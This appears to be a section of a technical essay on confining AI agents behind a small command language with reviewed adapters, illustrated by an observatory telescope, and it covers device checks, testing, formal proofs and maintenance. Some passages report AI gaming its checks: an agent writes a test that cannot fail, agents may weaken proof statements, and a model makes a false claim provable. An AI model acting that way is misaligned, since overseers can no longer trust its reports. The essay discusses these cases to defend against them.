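Each kind of device needs its own check because the dangers differ. A focuser has a limited range of travel, and a dome must not open in the rain. *PUDA* (2026) describes a system for automated laboratories that lets agents combine commands but leaves hardware control to reviewed driver code. According to the paper, safety limits for a particular device still belong in the driver, the validator, physical interlocks, laboratory procedures or human review.

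Software can supply some of these limits. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reads units and permitted ranges from the code that defines each experiment, and people add settings for quirks that the definition can't express. At the observatory, a program could likewise copy the range of right ascension from the mount's documentation, but someone who knows the camera would still have to supply the 30-degree rule.

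None of these papers reports how long its checks took to write, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose the 12 actions in the earlier cost example use four devices, and each device's check takes a person three days, including trials with the real equipment. The checks then take 12 days, which is two thirds of the 18 days that AI help saved on the adapters. A harmless device such as a weather station may need no check, while the check for a mount that must avoid the Sun along its whole path may take more than three days.

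The work of writing device checks depends on the number of devices, so it doesn't grow with each new adapter. `point`, `track` and any later adapter that moves the telescope go through the same check. An agent that wrote 500 adapters a year for the same four devices would need no new device checks. People would still have to review adapters that could spoil results or combine badly with others, but they wouldn't have to check whether each one could burn the camera.

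A person should write the device check, or at least compare it with the manual line by line, so that the check doesn't repeat a misreading in the adapter. The check is short enough for a person to do this.

The method works best where numbers can describe the danger. A payment service can refuse refunds above $50 or a second refund for the same order, whichever adapter sends the request. A mail server can limit the recipients and the number of messages, but it can't easily tell whether a message reveals something confidential. To address this, Agent libOS labels data and checks where it may go, but it can't control what a permitted recipient does with it.

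## Testing and proving adapters

Device checks limit the damage from a faulty adapter but don't catch every fault. To find the rest before release, a team can take five steps, starting with those that take the least effort: write down what the adapter should do, try it on a few examples, test it on random inputs, compare it with the real service, and prove correct the parts where a mistake would do the most harm.

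### The contract and the first examples

The contract for `point` fits on half a page:

- The adapter receives right ascension in degrees, from 0 up to 360, and declination in degrees, from −90 to 90.
- It moves the telescope once, to within 0.01 degrees of the requested position, and stays at least 30 degrees from the Sun on the way.
- It reports success only after the mount has stopped. If anything fails, it reports an error and doesn't try again.
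- It opens no files and contacts nothing except the mount.

An AI can draft the contract, but someone who knows the telescope has to approve each line, because every later step compares the adapter with the contract.

An example test gives the adapter one input and compares the result with an answer a person has worked out. For instance, 150 degrees should reach the mount's driver as 10 hours. This test alone would catch the missing division that pointed the telescope at the Sun. But a test at 0 degrees, the simplest position, would pass despite the missing division, because zero is the same in both units. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, point out that a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it in the code either.

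### Random inputs and stated properties

In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and software generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For `point`, the rule is that the position read back from the mount matches the request. With Hypothesis, the Python library that Maaz and colleagues used, the test might look like this:

```python
@given(ra=floats(0, 359.99), dec=floats(-90, 90))
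def test_point(ra, dec):
    mount = SimulatedMount()
    point(mount, ra, dec)
    assert separation(15 * mount.ra_hours, mount.dec, ra, dec) < 0.01
```

Here `separation` calculates the angle between two positions, using the same formula as the Sun rule. The simulated mount wraps large numbers around, as the real driver did. When the division is missing, the solstice request therefore leaves the telescope about 55 degrees off target. Nearly every other input fails too, so the test would find the fault almost at once.

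The test has to convert the mount's hours to degrees itself. Suppose an adapter wrongly divides by 24 instead of 15, and its own function for reading the position multiplies by 24. A request for 150 degrees goes out as 6.25 hours and comes back as 150 degrees, so a test that relied on that function would pass. At the solstice, the telescope would point about 3.5 degrees from the Sun. A person should therefore take the 15 in the last line from the mount's manual.

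Rare faults need more inputs. If a fault affects a share f of inputs, the chance that n random inputs reveal it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The adapter that loses the minus sign of −0° 30′ fails for declinations between −1° and 0°, which is 1° of the 180° range. A test with 100 random targets has a 43% chance of including a declination in that strip, and a test with 1,000 has a 99.6% chance. A simulated mount can run 1,000 movements in seconds.

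The same approach works for other adapters. After `note`, the log should end with exactly the text that the agent wrote. Any comment with an apostrophe, such as "can't see M101", fails this check, which shows that the adapter passes text to a shell. For refunds, the test can make the simulated shop lose one reply in ten and check that no request is paid twice.

Random inputs find far fewer bugs without a stated rule to check the results against. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, traditionally looks for crashes, so it would miss an adapter that sends the telescope to the wrong place without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

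AI can propose the rules as well. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and code, writes properties for it, and tests them. On more than 100 popular Python packages, it produced 984 bug reports. Of 50 that the researchers checked by hand, 56% described real bugs. A model also scored all the reports, and 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. The study used Claude Opus 4.1 and other models from that time, so current ones would probably do better.

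One of the agent's mistakes would remain a problem for any model. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

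In another run, the agent wrote a test that couldn't fail, because it had wrapped the whole test in code that caught and ignored errors. It noticed this on a second look, and the corrected test found a bug. A team can guard against such tests by breaking the adapter on purpose and checking that the tests fail. If someone removes the division by 15 and the tests still pass, they aren't checking that step.

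### Generating whole programs

A small language lets engineers test the whole boundary this way, from the parser to the simulated devices. Software can generate random programs from the grammar, run them, and check that every effect the devices record is in the permitted set S. With three actions, there are only 363 possible sequences of up to five lines. A computer can try all of them with many coordinates, including every short program that takes a picture without refocusing. With 12 actions, there are 1,884 sequences of up to three lines. A shell accepts so many commands and options that nobody could list its short programs or state what each should do.

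The software should also generate almost valid text, such as a line with a missing unit, and confirm that the parser rejects it. Joshi's scenario language comes with software that checks each run automatically, according to *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*.

Firetiger reported in March 2026 that it tests the boundary around its agents with generated inputs. The company sells AI agents that find problems in running software and direct coding agents to fix them, according to Sequoia Capital's *Firetiger*, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are safe to use. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wants code written by Claude to meet a higher bar than human code. He lists among the safeguards daily runs of fuzzers, which also test code with generated inputs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

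If a million random programs all pass, the failure rate for programs like them is probably below 3 in a million, but an attacker's program may be quite different. Random testing would also probably miss a trap door triggered by only one particular set of coordinates.

A custom language usually starts without tools for this kind of analysis, but agents can now build them. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits prepared to review the Miden VM, a system with its own assembly language and almost no developer tools. Over six months, the company's agents built a decompiler, a static analyser, editor support and a formal model of the machine. The tools found that the system used an input without validating it, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money from account holders. An adapter that forwards an unchecked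 file path has the same kind of fault. A language with only three telescope commands doesn't justify six months of work, since it needs only a program generator and simulated devices.

### The real service

A simulated mount behaves as its author thinks the real one does, so the adapter and the simulation may share a misunderstanding. The next step is to send the same requests to the simulated and real mounts and compare the results. For similar tests, many payment services offer a test account in which no real money moves. The observatory can use its real mount at night, when a wrong coordinate can't point the telescope at the Sun. Testing fifty targets at a minute each takes less than an hour.

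The observatory should also take a picture at some of the targets and match the stars against a catalogue, because the position the mount reports can be wrong. If the adapter sends year-2000 positions to a mount that expects current ones, the mount will report exactly the numbers it received, so the read-back test will pass and only the picture will show the error.

A test account can also differ from the live one, for instance in its limits or in how often replies get lost. So the first live refunds should be small, and a person should check them against the bank statement.

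Each of these steps takes little human time. Suppose a person spends an hour on each adapter's contract, an hour on its properties and two hours on the real service. For 12 adapters, that comes to six working days. Together with the 12 days for device checks, it uses up all 18 days that AI help saved on writing the adapters in the earlier example. But a careful team would also test and limit adapters written by people, so most of this work comes from confinement itself.

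### The price of proof

A machine-checked proof covers every input, while tests cover only the inputs someone tries. The proof is a series of logical steps written in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called the proof checker accepts it only if every step is valid.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for almost all software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code. At that rate, proving a 20-line adapter would take about ten working days, and proving 12 adapters would take about 120, more than the 94 days the whole language took without AI help. The comparison is rough, because an operating system is much harder to verify than an adapter.

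Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change these economics because a model can write the proof. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to read the proof.

Large projects in 2026 supported that prediction. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software on generated inputs. The work proceeded as follows:

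1. The team started from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds generated data into part of a library.
2. It turned each test into a formal statement that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB.
3. Claude wrote the proof, and Rocq checked it. Where Claude found a bug, it also patched the code.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that they run to about 180 million lines and led to fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

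The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach, programs that load other code as they run, or faulty hardware. People still have to trust this model and check that each formal statement matches its test. Fifteen people are credited on the work, so it still took expert labour.

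Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years is also uneven, because the seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash. The solstice adapter would have passed such a proof. In one case relevant to adapters, the project went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

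Other teams have proved more than the absence of crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging built on Signal's code, not the rest of the library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes how frontier models, with expert guidance, produced a proof about a complete Linux program for ordinary x86 processors. Both proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

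An observatory should prove the device check first, because it is short, seldom changes, and covers every adapter that moves the telescope. The proof should show that the check never forwards coordinates within 30 degrees of the Sun, whatever numbers it receives. The parser and the rule check come next. For a 20-line adapter, a thousand random tests and a night of trials on the real mount are probably enough.

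### What a proof can't settle

A proof can be valid and still not show what people wanted it to show. Suppose an AI has to prove that the solstice adapter sends the right number of hours. It could assume that the adapter's input is already in hours, which would make it correct to pass the number on unchanged. The checker would accept the proof, but the interpreter would still send degrees and the telescope would still turn towards the Sun.

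*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects real cases of formal statements that don't match the intended claim. In one, a model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, and it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

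The model of the program can be wrong too. Researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies on several servers, in a formal language. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the paper that introduced etcd's underlying method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code. An AI that modelled the observatory's mount from ASCOM's documentation might likewise describe a standard mount and miss that this one wraps large numbers around.

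Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expert verification, so they benefit from the view that experts remain necessary. But Anthropic's project took a similar precaution. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of the language. OpenNET reports that the team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

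Bugs also survive in the code around a proof. Ten AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes how an agent then ran it on generated inputs 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the software that runs all Lean programs. It also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which nobody had verified. That part read a file size from the archive and requested that much memory without checking the number, so a 156-byte file with a listed size in the exabytes crashed it. Adapters do similar work, since they pass numbers from one system to another.

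Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling a program "verified". Keles also considers a bug report easier for a person to judge than a proof, because the proof depends on definitions and models that are hard to review. For example, an astronomer can see at once that a telescope sent to 10 hours shouldn't be at 6, but would struggle to find a wrong assumption in a page of Lean.

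Even with the right contract, a proof about the adapter applies only to a mount that behaves as documented. If the manufacturer changes how the driver handles large numbers, the proof remains valid but no longer applies to the telescope. The working adapter should therefore include the read-back, as its tests do. After every movement, the adapter can compare the mount's position with the requested one and stop the program if they differ. The comparison comes too late to protect the camera, which still needs the device check, but it can save the rest of the night's observing.

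## Maintaining the language and its adapters

A new version of a mount's driver can make a tested adapter wrong. In the earlier cost example, maintenance was assumed to take 20 days a year, more than any other item when AI helped. The work has four sources: outside services change, users need actions the language lacks, stored programs have to move to new versions, and documentation has to be updated.

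### When the outside service changes

Many services number their releases in three parts, such as 2.4.1. Under semantic versioning, the usual convention, developers raise the first number when a change could break programs that use the service. *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) compared successive specifications of 3,075 web APIs and found at least one breaking change in 54% of the releases that changed the first number, 50% of those that changed only the second, and 51% of those that changed only the third. The version number was therefore almost no guide to whether an adapter would still work.

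The specifications came from public GitHub repositories, and the provider of a large commercial service may be more careful. Stripe's *Versioning* promises monthly releases with no breaking changes and two major releases a year that may contain them. An adapter also uses only a few operations, so many breaking changes don't affect it. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software libraries, reports that most programs exposed to such changes don't fail.

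Tool servers seem to change a lot. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 of them through 9,273 versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The researchers also tested a separate group of remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

Unlike a dead server, a server whose behaviour has changed may not produce an error. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) found calls that two versions of a server both accept but carry out differently. If a call to GitHub's server doesn't specify whether a new repository is private, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. A company that went back to version 1.3 after a problem could publish its code by accident. In two other servers, the behaviour changed while the relevant tool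 description stayed the same, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the change.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry of MCP servers. Of the servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. Many of these changes may be harmless, since even a reworded description counts as a change. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a team that wants to know when a tool changes has to run its own tests on a schedule.

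### Missing actions, old programs and old examples

Tratt (2008) writes in *Evolving a DSL implementation* that small languages "typically evolve quite radically throughout their lifetime". Philips has a language for the rules that control how its medical X-ray machines move, for example when to slow down near a patient. Schuts, Alonso and Hooman (2021) report in *Industrial Experiences with the Evolution of a DSL* that the original grammar listed every movement, zone and action of one type of machine. To cover a whole family of machines, Philips had to rework the language in nine steps over half a year.

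After each change to the grammar, the team edited the stored programs by hand. It then regenerated the machine's C++ code, compared it with the code from before the change, and corrected the generator or the program until the two matched. An observatory could do the same by running the old and new versions of each program on simulated devices and comparing the effects.

That comparison matters most when a word keeps its spelling but changes its meaning. If `focus` used to run an automatic routine and now moves the focuser to a fixed position, every stored program that uses it still parses but does something different. In *Exploring DSL Evolutionary Patterns in Practice*, Mengerink, van der Sanden and colleagues studied more than 20 languages at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. They counted 865 file revisions in which only the meaning of a language changed, and 368 in which only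 the syntax did. They also argue that no software can decide in general whether an old program has an equivalent under the new meaning.

A designer can avoid much of this trouble by never redefining a word. New behaviour gets a new word, such as `focus_fixed`, and the old word keeps working until nobody uses it. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) similarly recommends that tool servers keep supporting old schemas during a migration period.

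AI can help update the programs that do have to change. In *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, Allain and Khelladi (2026) had models write reusable rules for updating code instead of rewriting each program. GPT-5.4 did well, but smaller models struggled with complex migrations. A person can review one rule and apply it to hundreds of programs, though the results still need the comparison on simulated devices.

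Documentation takes work even when the language hasn't changed. When ASML introduced a new documentation website, engineers had to update the links in error messages across most of the programs that translate its languages. An agent also depends on its guide and examples far more than an experienced engineer does. Liu and colleagues had an AI modify 123 tool servers in realistic ways, and the task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about 14%. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. The agents received descriptions of the modified tools, so scores might fall further if the prompt still contained examples for the old ones.

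### How a narrow language becomes general

Suppose an astronomer wants to shift the telescope after every five exposures, so the designer adds a loop. Another wants to stop when clouds arrive, which requires a condition. Following a comet requires variables and arithmetic. Then someone buys a filter wheel that only has a Python library, so the designer adds a `call` action that can run any Python function. Each request is reasonable, but the language can now do nearly everything Python can, and the model is better at writing Python.

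*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a language that PayPal tried out for shopping agents. A workflow is a list of steps, and software checks it for faults such as undefined variables before the workflow runs. The grammar includes `forEach`, which repeats steps for every item in a list, and `when`, which chooses between two branches. Daunis deliberately left out unlimited recursion and arbitrary code execution.

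The grammar also has `function`, which runs custom code that a developer has registered under a name. This code can read and change the workflow's variables and call outside services, including payment systems. In one example, a workflow passes a price and a region to `calculateTax`, which gets the tax rate from another service and stores the result in a variable.

The workflow's text contains only a custom function's name and arguments, so a checker that reads the text can't determine what the function will do. A `forEach` loop over a fixed list ends after the last item, but a custom function might never finish. The checker therefore can't guarantee that the workflow will end, or determine which variables and outside systems it will change. Daunis calls custom functions "escape hatches" for people who need more direct control of the language model, and concedes that they break the declarative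 approach, in which a workflow is data that software can analyse.

In return, the language could handle tasks its designer hadn't planned for. In PayPal's preliminary trial, adding a tool or changing a workflow took 2 hours, compared with 8.5 in ordinary code, though Daunis doesn't report how much of the difference came from custom functions.

A workflow can stay confined even if it uses custom functions. Developers register the functions before the workflow runs, so each one is a new action with its own adapter, and a team can review it as such. The team might well approve `calculateTax`, but it should reject a function that accepts code as its argument, because that would give every workflow a general tool.

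Philips opened its language in a similar way. Engineers can now define an action by giving it a name and linking it to a hand-written C++ class. The roughly 40 engineers who use the language no longer need its maintainers to add every new movement or zone. However, the build process checks only that the class for an action exists, not that it does what the action's name suggests. If an agent wrote programs in such a language, it would have to be prevented from changing the file of definitions.

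### A rule for new requests

*LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* advises judging a boundary by the effects its actions can trigger and the combinations it allows, instead of asking whether the language is Turing-complete (able to express any computation). A designer can turn this into two questions about each request:

1. What new effects does it permit?
2. Can the checker still decide, before a program runs, everything it could decide before?

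If a request enlarges the permitted set S, the owner of the equipment should decide, because the owner bears the damage. If it leaves S alone and the checker can still do its job, the designer can accept it. At the observatory, the answers might look like this:

| Request | New effects | Can the checker still decide? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some steps ten times | None | Yes, by writing out all ten | Accept |
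| Take a different branch if clouds arrive | None | Yes, by checking both branches | Accept |
| Wait for clear sky, then point | None | No, because the Sun moves about a degree a day and the wait has no limit | Accept if the wait ends at dawn |
| Point at coordinates measured during the run | None | No, because the coordinates don't exist yet | Split into two programs |
| Close the dome | The dome moves | Yes | Ask the owner |
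| Run any Python function | Anything the account permits | No | Refuse |

For the fourth request, the first program takes the picture. The agent then reads the result and writes a second program with fixed coordinates, so the interpreter can check each program in full. If the designer allowed measured coordinates, a check at the mount would still protect the camera, but a reviewer could no longer tell from the program where the telescope would point.

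The designer can also leave out a requested feature without preventing the model from doing the task, since the model can use an isolated generator to print repetitive programs. But some requests reveal a gap in the language. *A Case Study In Evidence-Based DSL Evolution* tested a language for digital forensics against the changes its programs were likely to need. Most of these changes were easy to express, but some suggested that the language needed a better design.

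### Regenerating an adapter means checking it again

When a service changes, an AI can read the release notes and write a new adapter in minutes. But the new adapter is new trusted code, and the old adapter's test results don't apply to it.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bad repairs pass a quick check. The study used 73 small programs, 66 of them affected by documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. Some of these changes cause no error. For example, Python's `sum` function became more accurate, so its results may no longer match totals a company has already stored.

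In the main experiment, a repair was a choice among prepared pieces of code, so the researchers could test every possible wrong repair. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of them. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. Three inputs from an AI that saw only the release notes and the visible requirements did nearly as well, at 7%.

The results were less reassuring when models wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without errors, the extra input cut the share accepted from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and its share fell only from 71% to 48%.

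Suppose a new version of the mount's driver rejects a right ascension of 24 hours, which the old one treated as zero. An adapter that converts 359.99 degrees to hours and rounds to two decimals gets 24.00. Tests on typical targets would all pass, but a person who read the release notes would know to test a target just below 24 hours.

To estimate the yearly cost, suppose that each of the 12 adapters changes twice a year, which would match Stripe's schedule. Checking an adapter takes half a day, as in the earlier testing estimate:

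12 adapters × 2 changes × 0.5 days = 12 days a year

This leaves 8 of the assumed 20 days for everything else, such as writing the changes, migrating programs and updating examples. If AI saves three quarters of that work but none of the checking, maintenance falls from 20 days to 14. The language saves 21 days of review a year, so about 7 would be left to offset the time spent building it.

Half a day may be an overestimate for a recheck, because the contract and the tests already exist. If a quarter of a day is enough, checking takes 6 days a year. But easy regeneration could also increase the total. A team that had an AI rewrite all 12 adapters every month, whether or not they needed it, would spend 72 days a year on checking at half a day each. It makes more sense to leave a working adapter alone and ask the AI for the smallest change when something breaks, since a reviewer can read one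 altered line faster than a new file.

Software can take over part of the rechecking. Kim and Kang wrote four reviewed profiles, which extract the security-relevant behaviour of particular tools from a server's source code. Of 32 official releases, 29 needed no change to the profiles, and three went to a person for review. If the observatory's 24 yearly changes followed the same pattern, a person would need to examine only two or three of them closely. But someone has to write the profiles and keep them correct, and they can't be used on a driver whose source code isn't available.

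An update can also arrive between a program's approval and its execution. If an astronomer approves a program in the afternoon and someone replaces the `point` adapter before dark, the approval was for different code. The interpreter should record the adapter versions with each approval and request approval again if any have changed. Kim and Kang's system is less strict. It lets a waiting call run on a new version if a check made when the agent wrote the call showed that the call's effects would stay within the approved limits.

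Keeping the old version for good isn't a safe alternative, because it can leave a team with flaws that later versions fix. For example, version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a tool server for databases, let a call change data in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejects the same call.

### Retiring a language

Checking 12 adapters takes 12 days a year, or about one day per action. Removing four actions that nobody uses would save four days a year, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that it would barely affect the agent's performance. The same reasoning applies to the whole language. A group that builds one for a single sky survey can plan from the start to archive it when the survey ends.

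*LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* recommends keeping an archived language out of the material that the model loads by default. The language's adapters can still have working credentials after this is done because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the agent that chooses an action and the software that holds the credentials may be separate.

Unplanned abandonment appears to be common. Kraishan found that of the registered servers that listed a GitHub repository, about one in seven (2,548) no longer had source code at that address. Some of the owners may have moved the code or made it private, but anyone still using these servers can't inspect the code they run.

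A team that retires a language on purpose should do the following:

1. Stop accepting programs, and cancel any that are waiting for approval, darkness or another attempt.
2. Revoke the adapters' credentials at each service. Deleting the settings file isn't enough, because a backup may contain a copy.
3. Shut down the interpreter and tool server, and remove their registry entries. Keep control of any web domain that old clients may still contact, since a stranger could register it after it expires.
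4. Remove the guide, examples and tool descriptions from the agent's input.
5. Leave each device check running for as long as any other program can move the device. If the check holds the only connection to the mount, someone who removes it may restore direct access.

The archive should contain the grammar, the contracts, the tests and the stored programs, so that people can find out what the telescope did and why. The archived system probably won't keep working for long. Liu and colleagues report that old versions of real tool servers often fail because of broken dependencies. If the survey restarts two years later, the team should treat the archived adapters as unreviewed drafts and allow about six days to check all 12 before issuing new credentials.
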